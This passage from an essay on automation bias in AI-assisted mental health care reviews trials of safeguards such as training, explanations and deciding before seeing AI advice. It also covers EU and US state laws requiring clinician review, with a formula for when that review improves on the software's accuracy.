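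Doctors who take nothing from a report may also be reviewing it poorly. Experts rated the quality of PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 on average and the doctors' at 2.49, without knowing which were which. The gap probably exaggerates PreA's advantage, because the experts had also helped to evaluate PreA during its development and their ratings included the blank notes. But if PreA's reports were even somewhat better, some patients might have benefited from their doctors using them more.

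The trial excluded people with psychological disorders, and its consultations lasted three or four minutes. A psychiatric assessment depends much more on the patient's own account, which a chatbot like PreA collects in advance.

### Clinicians who felt better prepared

Some NHS services in England use AI to collect information before a mental health assessment. *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness*, a preprint linked to Limbic, which makes AI tools for these services, surveyed 131 clinicians in nine of them. The clinicians reported greater wellbeing, better performance and less mental effort in assessments when they had information from the AI tool than when they did not.

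The clinicians rated their own performance, and nobody checked whether their assessments were more accurate. In the comparison cases, they had to rely on sources such as a family doctor's referral or a telephone intake. If those sources contained less information, the benefit may have come from having more information, regardless of how it was collected. A company that sells such tools also has an interest in a favourable result, which is a good reason to want independently measured outcomes.

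Feeling better prepared helps a tired clinician, but it is weak evidence of good review. The prescribers in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment felt about as confident after wrong advice as without any. Less mental effort could mean that the tool had organised the facts well, or that clinicians were checking them less. The reported benefits were larger when workloads were heavier, which is also one of the conditions in which people are most likely to miss a machine's mistakes.

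## Trials of ways to make review more independent

A clinician's review is independent to the extent that it is based on evidence about the patient and would have reached the same conclusion without the software's answer. Researchers have tested several ways to make review more independent, mostly with radiologists and general physicians. A good safeguard would help clinicians reject wrong advice without also making them reject correct advice.

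### Training

Training in AI should help if it teaches clinicians where language models tend to go wrong. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI training for users of their autism software because the trainees in their study did so badly when the software was wrong.

The best evidence on trained clinicians comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the supporting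 evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

Physicians offered sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That difference is across all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

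Training therefore does not remove the effect of wrong advice. The trial can't show whether training reduces it, because both groups of physicians had taken the course. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point loss combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Clinicians might learn more from reviewing cases with planted errors, and finding out immediately which errors they missed, than from a general course. Qazi and colleagues did not test this, and their trial was not about mental health care.

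### Explanations

An explanation should help a clinician catch an error if it contains something the clinician can check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that warns people about manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier research as finding that explanations help only when checking them is easier than doing the task. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, used two tasks where checking is easier: finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, and partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced it less. A wrong diagnosis of depression is much harder to spot than a wrong path that someone has traced.

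Radiology is somewhere in between, because the doctor can always look at the image again. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

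| Format of the advice | AI's first answer was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

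The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors notice the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated far fewer of the model's wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list, but about as many as those who saw an answer alone.

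Some of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, which could account for up to 5 points of this format's 7.2-point advantage over the bare answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning format, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

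The result for the list is surprising because doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. The advice was wrong about different cases in each format, which makes the comparison less exact. But the same thing could easily happen in psychiatry. If the software offered Owen five mood and anxiety disorders for Denise, he might spend his time choosing among them and never ask about the vodka.

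Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital relying on staff opinion alone would have had no reason to avoid the list.

### Sending the reader back to the evidence

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested a more modest kind of explanation. Their 56 participants, a mix of medical students on clinical placements, residents and senior doctors, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. They had AI advice, which was wrong on six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that named the part of the image to inspect and the signs to look for there, but gave no further opinion about the diagnosis.

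When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray an average of 8.5 times, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% without the card, but still accepted more than four in ten. Han and colleagues do not treat the difference in rejection rates as evidence of better diagnosis.

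A psychiatric recommendation is not based on an image, so the nearest equivalent is probably a quotation from the patient, linked to the conclusion it supports. If triage software rated Denise "low risk", it could quote the sentence from her telephone call that it relied on, and Owen could read what came before and after. He could then at least catch invented statements and remarks attributed to the wrong person, such as the brother's drinking in the therapy note.

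Software that links its output to passages in a record already exists. The language model at Headway cited text from each note, but nobody tested whether the citations helped auditors catch its errors. The autism software that Leroy and colleagues tested bases its suggestion only on a count of the behaviours it has underlined, so clinicians could see every step. They still felt confident whether or not the suggestion was right. They could also move a slider that made the labelling stricter or more lenient, which could change the suggested diagnosis. A careful user can use the slider to see how easily the suggestion changes, but a user could also adjust it until the suggestion matched their own opinion.

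A quotation is easy to verify but may still mislead. The reader can confirm that Denise said she was "sleeping all right" without learning whether it was true, or whether she said something more worrying two minutes later. Quotations can all be accurate while the conclusion is wrong, like the feature lists in the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues. Software could reduce this problem by quoting the strongest passages both for and against its conclusion.

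Quotations also can't cover what the patient left out. In radiology, the card prompted doctors to recheck the X-ray, which contained the evidence. In psychiatry, much of the evidence has to come from the patient, so a better card might give Owen questions to ask Denise, such as whether she is eating and why she gave away her dog. No trial seems to have tested either kind of card with mental health clinicians.

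### Deciding before seeing the advice

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

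Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. In their experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with two designs that only explained its advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A service that lets staff choose the design they like most could therefore end up with the least effective one.

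The simplest forcing step is to make the clinician decide first. Owen would record how urgent he thought Denise's case was before seeing the software's category, so he would have to form his own view. The service would have a record of both judgments and could tell whether he had agreed with the software or deferred to it, which it can't do from a single click.

*If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on such measures, describes an earlier experiment in which some radiologists gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's and others gave theirs after. Those who gave their diagnosis first agreed with the AI less and found it less helpful. Whether less agreement is an improvement depends on how often the AI was right.

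A newer trial suggests that when the AI is good, having clinicians answer before they see its advice could reduce their accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who answered before consulting the AI scored 75% on their first answers and 82% on their final ones. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by about 9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

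In the trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing it, and made them worse in 12. When an AI outperforms its users, following it raises their scores, so independence can lower the average. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether deciding first would have helped physicians catch them.

The procedure also made the AI less independent. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the model to ignore these answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Physicians who answered first would have found this agreement more reassuring than they should have. Software could avoid the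 problem by generating and saving the AI's answer before the clinician enters one, then showing it afterwards.

### What deciding first costs

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who decided before seeing the software's answer took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 physicians in that group had skipped or changed some of the steps, and without them the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a nurse with 30 referrals would need another 46 minutes, and a tired nurse might well enter a quick guess just to reveal the answer.

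The order of the steps may not account for all of the extra time. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that displayed suggestions throughout a conversation, so doctors had no chance to finish their own assessment first. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Consultations still took 10.7% longer with the assistant than without it, and doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three more often (75% versus 62%).

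Cusacovich and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, also measured how often doctors repeated its mistakes. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and in 39% where it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. But even without seeing the suggestion, doctors often make the same mistake as the AI. Having doctors decide before they see the suggestion can't correct those errors, and may make doctors more confident in them.

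Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did not share the dislike that Buçinca and colleagues found. Of those who decided first, 98% enjoyed working with the system and 95% would use it in their daily work, though people who volunteer for an AI study probably like AI more than most. Patients may also prefer that doctors decide first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, an experiment with written scenarios, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor consulted it only after assessing the patient independently.

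Deciding first may suit mental health clinicians less well, because they can end up defending their first diagnosis. *Bias in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that psychologists tended to confirm an initial diagnosis at each of three successive opportunities, at rates of 90%, 84% and 77%. Bashkirova and Krpan found that professionals similarly preferred AI advice that matched their own view. Clinicians who decide first could therefore stop deferring to the AI but start looking for agreement instead. Writing down the evidence for and against each part of a decision, which the study of psychologists recommends for diagnosis in general, might help. Owen could record what he had noticed about Denise before seeing the category, without yet choosing one himself.

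A first judgment doesn't always hold either, as Ryan and colleagues found with primary care physicians.

The most relevant test of cognitive forcing is an experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI Watchdog*. Its 373 participants judged the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with advice from a biased AI, and three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias in their decisions. It is unclear from the citation whether the participants were clinicians. The steps may have failed because thinking harder about a short description adds no information about the patient, so participants may have had nothing to weigh against the AI's advice.

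Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, report that asking computer-simulated psychologists to confirm their decisions raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 23%. The program contained a rule that turned weakly supported overrides into acceptances, so the result follows largely from the researchers' assumptions. Higher acceptance is also a questionable goal for a safeguard unless the advice is nearly always right.

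### Challenging the belief in objectivity

A clinician can take a course, read an explanation and decide before seeing the software's advice, yet still believe that the software is free of human prejudice. A service could address that belief directly by publishing the software's error rates for different patient groups or by stating whose judgments the software learned from. No published trial seems to have tested whether either disclosure helps clinicians catch wrong advice.

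Psychiatric AI tools can have biases worth disclosing. Information for Practice's *Study Shows AI Risk Prediction Tools in Psychiatry Can Reinforce Systemic Bias* describes research led by the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Canada, in which models that predict aggression on psychiatric wards overestimated the risk for marginalised groups. Clinicians' own ratings also vary in ways a model could copy. According to Psychiatric News' *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), staff were more likely to consider patients a high risk for violence if the police had accompanied them to the emergency department.

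If a model learned from ratings like those, a screen that reads "violence risk: high" would present the result as a fact about the patient. "Staff at this hospital would probably have rated this patient high risk" would describe the same output more accurately, and might prompt a nurse to ask whether the police escort had influenced the rating. The rating could still be right, since the police may have come because the patient had attacked someone.

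Error rates could be even more useful if they are measured properly. In the invented clinic with groups A and B, comparing the model with the clinic's own records would show no errors for either group, because the model reproduces those records perfectly. Publishing that result would strengthen the belief that the model is objective. The service would first have to give a sample of patients a careful independent assessment. This would show that its doctors had recorded depression in 80% of the group A patients who had it, but in only 40% of those in group B.

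A clinician could use those figures to correct the model's estimates:

corrected estimate = model's estimate ÷ share of real cases on record.

This gives 40% ÷ 0.8 = 50% for group A and 20% ÷ 0.4 = 50% for group B, which is the true rate in both. The correction works here because the doctors never recorded depression in anyone who didn't have it. A clinician couldn't make this correction from a general warning that "AI may be biased", because it doesn't indicate which estimates are too low or by how much. Such a warning might only make clinicians reject more advice of every kind, as the sceptical annotators did.

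The closest test of disclosure is a second trial from the group in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating from three other language models and a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

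That result is the most encouraging for any of these safeguards when advice is wrong, but it may not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models often do share the errors they make naturally, as they did when they overestimated depression scores for every group, and a light based on their assessments could be green for a wrong answer. The trial also combined the general accuracy figure with the case-by-case light, so it's unclear which of them helped. The light may have led physicians to check the right cases, or physicians may have just deferred to the three other models.

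Neither cue concerned patient groups or the people behind the training data. A trial could test disclosures about both by randomly assigning mental health clinicians to see a score alone, a score with error rates by patient group, or a score with a statement of whose judgments it reproduces. The researchers would include both right and wrong scores and ask each clinician how objective they considered the tool. If a disclosure made clinicians consider the tool less objective but they accepted just as many wrong scores, belief in its objectivity was probably not why they deferred.

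## When a clinician's review adds anything

Most laws that place a clinician between an AI system and a patient require her to review the system's advice, but do not require anyone to check whether the review works. A service can therefore obey the law and still make worse decisions than the software would alone. Whether its decisions are worse depends on how often the software is right, how many of its mistakes the clinician corrects, and how often she replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

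### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it. The developer must also make it possible for them to stay aware that people may follow such output automatically or trust it too much.

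Awareness may not help much, since planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility is divided unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A developer can design a screen that makes errors easy to see, but the hospital decides how many referrals a nurse reviews in an afternoon.

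Article 14 requires a second human check only for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must usually verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for a diagnosis or a suicide-risk score.

None of this applies yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Software that diagnoses depression would probably count as a medical device and come under the later date. An AI scribe that only drafts notes might not count as high-risk.

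In the United States, the first restrictions have come from the states. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Most of these states also restrict how human therapists use AI. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025) prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate a treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

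The Illinois act does not define "review", so it does not distinguish between spending an hour with the patient's records and clicking once. Its definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians, so the duty to review does not expressly cover psychiatrists.

Two other laws from 2025 do require clinicians to check accuracy. Texas requires providers who use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment to check its information for accuracy before entering it in a patient's electronic record, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025). Nevada allows therapists to use AI only for administrative work and requires them to "independently review the accuracy" of whatever it compiles, in the words of a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

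The newer laws mostly go back to requiring a professional's approval. According to the law firm Orrick, Maine's law prohibits AI recommendations and treatment plans without a professional's review and approval. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) permits AI tools if the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". The act covers physicians and treats prohibited uses of AI as unprofessional conduct.

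The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August 2026, also regulates when the review happens. AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only while the clinician is taking part in real time, so a therapist can't let a chatbot treat clients overnight and read the transcripts in the morning. The act makes an exception for supervised research. It also exempts tools for session summaries, safety planning and mood monitoring, provided that they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Session summaries can still contain errors, such as attributing a brother's drinking to the patient.

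The states differ on who is responsible for a mistake. Illinois holds the professional fully responsible for the system's outputs. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) makes clinicians responsible for their clinical judgment and for reasonable oversight, but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". This distinction could be hard to apply, because a bad treatment plan that a clinician has approved is both the vendor's output and her own judgment.

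Requiring human review is politically popular. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) describes a bill that would have required a licensed professional to assess AI's therapy decisions. California's legislature passed it by votes of 40 to 0 and 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### When review improves on the software

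Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, such as "urgent" and "routine", so that overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let *a* be the share of the software's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the clinician corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. After her review,

accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The first part of the sum is the right advice that she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong advice that she corrects. Without her, accuracy would be *a*. Her review is an improvement only if (1 − a)c is larger than af, or in other words if

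c/f > a/(1 − a).

If the software classifies 80 of 100 referrals correctly, and the clinician corrects 30% of its mistakes (c) but wrongly overrides 10% of its right answers (f), she fixes 6 referrals and spoils 8. That leaves 78 correct, two fewer than the software alone. Her ratio of c to f is 3, and at this accuracy it must be more than 4 for her review to improve the result.

This clinician can partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since she is three times as likely to override a wrong one. But the software gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so she still overrides more right answers than wrong ones. This problem grows as the software improves.

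| Software's accuracy | c/f must exceed | Accuracy after this clinician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 66% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 78% |
| 90% | 9 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 87% |

If software is right 95% of the time and a clinician corrects 30% of its mistakes, her review raises accuracy only if she overrides fewer than 1.6% of its right answers. She may well become more selective once she learns how reliable the software is, but she will probably also catch fewer of its mistakes. Her review improves only if the share of right answers she overrides falls by a larger proportion than the share of mistakes she corrects.

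The formula overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that a reviewer who notices a mistake will correct it. A prescriber who rejects a bad antidepressant still has to find a good one among the alternatives. Reviewed advice should also be compared with the clinician's unaided decisions, as well as with the software's advice. If this clinician would have been right 85% of the time on her own, a service with software that is right 80% of the time would do better to switch it off.

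### When some mistakes do more harm than others

So far every mistake has counted equally, but a service should care more about leaving a suicidal patient on a waiting list than about an unnecessary phone call. With harm taken into account, review is worthwhile if

c/f > a/(1 − a) × (harm from a wrong override ÷ harm from an uncorrected mistake).

Suppose the software labels 1,000 referrals "routine" and is right about 950 of them. The same clinician overrides 15 of the 50 wrong labels and 95 of the right ones, and phones all 110 patients that day. Accuracy drops from 95% to 87%. But if missing an emergency does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary call, her overrides prevent 300 units of harm and cause 95. They reduce harm overall as long as she overrides wrong labels at more than 0.95 times the rate at which she overrides right ones, although improving accuracy would require more than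 19 times that rate.

Now suppose the software labels another 1,000 referrals "urgent" and is again right about 950. Overriding a label moves the patient to the eight-week list. The clinician spares the service 15 unnecessary calls but leaves 95 people in danger without help, a net harm of 1,885 units. Her overrides would do more good than harm only if her ratio were above 380.

The same clinician's review is valuable when the label is low urgency but dangerous when it is high urgency. A service could therefore let any clinician raise a patient's urgency alone but require a second clinician to agree before anyone lowers it. Requiring a typed reason before every override, by contrast, makes raising and lowering urgency equally hard.

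The figure of 20 is a value judgment, and the right number depends partly on staffing. If a team has no spare appointments, an unnecessary hour-long call takes that time from another patient, who might be the one in danger.

### A clinician who trusts the software more than herself

A conscientious clinician can conclude that she should never correct the software. Suppose there are again two possible answers, equally likely, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She believes the software is right 85% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

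- The software is right and she is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or 21.25%, of all cases.
- She is right and the software is wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or 11.25%, of all cases.

She and the software disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the software is right in 65% of those (21.25 ÷ 32.5). With nothing else to go on, she will be right more often if she always defers to the software. But then *c* and *f* are both zero, and the service gets the software's 85% accuracy whether or not she reads the cases. She is a deferential overseer who corrects nothing because she has thought carefully about who is more likely to be right.

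A clinician has more reason to defer to the software if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong in the same 10% of cases, for example, they disagree in only 20%, and the software is right in three-quarters of those.

The argument depends on the 85% figure being correct, and perceived objectivity can inflate that figure. A clinician who assumes that software is accurate because it has no moods might estimate its accuracy at 85% when it is actually 70%. She would then defer to it in every disagreement, believing this to be modest, and lower her own accuracy from 75% to 70%.

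The answer changes when the clinician knows something about the patient that the software doesn't. Suppose she has treated a patient through two earlier episodes of depression and recognises how a third is starting, which makes her 95% sure in this case. If the software is 85% accurate, the probability that it is right and she is wrong is 0.85 × 0.05, or 4.25%, and the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.95, or 14.25%. If they disagree, the software has only a 23% chance of being right, so she should override it. Under these assumptions, the same is true whenever her confidence in a particular case is higher than the software's accuracy.

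Suppose she has this kind of knowledge about one patient in five and is right on 70% of the others, so her overall accuracy is still 75%.

| What she does when they disagree | Wrong advice corrected (c) | Right advice overridden (f) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Always follows her own judgment | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Follows her own judgment only when she has private knowledge | 19% | 1% | 87% |

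The best of these policies corrects less than a fifth of the software's mistakes, so an audit that looked only at cases where the software was wrong would again favour the wrong reviewer. The gain of two percentage points is also fragile, because it depends on her being right 95% of the time when she feels 95% sure. In the experiments with wrong advice, clinicians' confidence predicted their accuracy poorly.

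Even a clinician who thinks the software is probably right may have good reason to override it. In the first example, the clinician was right in 35% of disagreements. If she thinks a patient is in danger and the software does not flag the danger, she should call as long as missing an emergency would do more than about twice the harm of an unnecessary call.

But emergencies are much rarer than one referral in two. Suppose they make up 5% of referrals, and the software and the clinician are as accurate about emergencies as about everything else. When she rates a referral urgent and the software rates it routine, the software is now right 97% of the time, so the call is worth making only if a missed emergency does more than about 36 times the harm of an unnecessary call. When the software rates a referral urgent and she rates it routine, the software is right only 9% of the time, although it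 is more accurate than she is overall. She needs more than a single figure for the software's accuracy to decide what to do in either case.

### Whether oversight rules protect patients

The best-known criticism of oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green, an American researcher in technology policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm that nobody would trust by itself by saying that a person will catch its errors. When the person misses them, the blame moves from the agency and the vendor to a front-line worker.

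Green wrote about public bodies such as courts and welfare offices, but the argument applies easily to clinics. A mental health service might refuse to let a suicide-risk score decide who gets an appointment, but accept the same score if a nurse has to sign it off. If the nurse's ratio of c to f is too low, her review makes the tool acceptable to the service without making it safer. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is reviewing it.

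A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and says there is no evidence that oversight works. That seems too strong, because the pathologists who estimated tumour cells seemed partly able to tell the AI's good advice from its bad. Green's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume review works before testing it.

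Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone has to be answerable to the patient, and a licensing board can discipline a psychologist but not a statistical model. A patient also has to consent to treatment, which is hard to do properly without a person who can explain the plan and change it.

The accuracy formula leaves out the patient's values, which also matter. Suppose the software recommends a sedating antidepressant for Denise because she sleeps badly. The drug may help her sleep, but she drives a bus and would rather sleep badly than give up work while she adjusts to it. A prescriber who chooses something else has made a good decision, but an audit that compared that choice with an expert panel's preferred drug would count it as a wrong override and raise *f*.

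This reply is convincing about why patients need a clinician, but it doesn't show that the clinician makes the software safer. A prescriber could discuss Denise's job carefully and still miss a wrong diagnosis. It is also unfair to hold clinicians responsible for software mistakes they had no realistic chance of finding, which is a problem for the Illinois rule on full responsibility. Rhode Island's rule is easier on clinicians, but could leave a patient with a harder claim against a vendor.

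A third position is that clinicians should sometimes just defer. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a general argument for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that people should follow an authority when they would do better by following it than by acting on their own judgment, and that its directive should then replace their reasoning on the matter rather than be added to it. Someone who follows an expert only when they already agree gains nothing, like the nurse who accepted the triage tool's answers only when they matched hers.

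In a clinic, this argument would mean that clinicians defer to the software on narrow questions where someone has tested it on similar patients and the clinician has no extra information. Few mental health tools have been tested this way, so the argument currently applies to little of what clinicians review.

Deferring to AI may also gradually weaken clinicians' own skills. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After they began using it regularly, the rate at which they found growths without it fell from 28% to 22%. The study covered only one specialty, and nobody knows whether psychiatrists would lose their skills in the same way. But services expect the clinicians who defer to AI to take over when it is wrong or unavailable.

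It is unclear whether this kind of deference satisfies the law. Article 14 protects a person's power to override the system in any particular situation, but has no rule on how often they should use it. In Illinois, a therapist who read a treatment plan, found nothing to add and approved it would seem to have reviewed it, but that would be hard to call a review if she had decided beforehand to approve every plan.

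### What a service could measure

Meaningful oversight is human review that can detect and correct the system's errors. The override rate, which many systems record automatically, doesn't show whether a service has this. The clinician who corrected 30% of mistakes and overrode 10% of right answers changed 14 referrals in every 100, and accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. A colleague who corrected 70% of mistakes and never overrode a right answer would change the same number, but accuracy would rise to 94%.

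To tell them apart, the service needs cases where it already knows the answer. It could mix invented or old referrals into the normal workload, some with planted errors and some with correct advice, and remove them before they affect anyone's care. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The service needs both kinds of case because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

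| Condition for meaningful oversight | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The service knows how accurate the software is | Agreement with a careful independent assessment, for each label and patient group | The only comparison is with the service's own old records |
| Reviewers can tell wrong advice from right | Override rates on planted errors and on right advice | c/f is below the ratio the software's accuracy requires, after weighting for harm |
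| Reviewers have evidence that the software lacks | How often they speak to the patient or open the original record | They see only the software's summary |
| Overriding is practical | Time per review, and the steps needed to accept or to override | Accepting takes one click and overriding takes an hour |
| Reviewers keep their skills | Accuracy on a sample of cases without the software, repeated every year | Accuracy falls from one year to the next |

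The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the software makes. A service that plants only wrong dates, which are easy to spot, will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. An independent assessment of a few hundred real cases would show which errors are common and provide the value of *a* for the formula.

Small tests give imprecise rates. If a team corrects 15 of 50 planted errors, its true correction rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. If it overrides 10 of 100 right answers, its true override rate could be about 6% to 17%. A test of that size can't show whether the team's ratio is above or below 4, let alone 19. Most services would have to pool results across teams and couldn't rank individual clinicians.

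A service that finds the ratio too low could limit review to the labels where overriding does more good than harm, or have the reviewer phone the patient before deciding, so that the reviewer has new information to add. If neither helps, Green would have the service withdraw the tool unless it is good enough to use without the reviewer. Green would also want this evidence before the service adopted the tool, when a bad result is still easy to act on.

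A therapist who works alone and signs AI-drafted notes can't run such a test on herself, because she would know where the errors were. A professional body could run it for her by sending the same session recordings and draft notes to several hundred members and counting how many corrected each mistake. If it published the results by type of error, she would at least know which parts of a note her colleagues most often get wrong.
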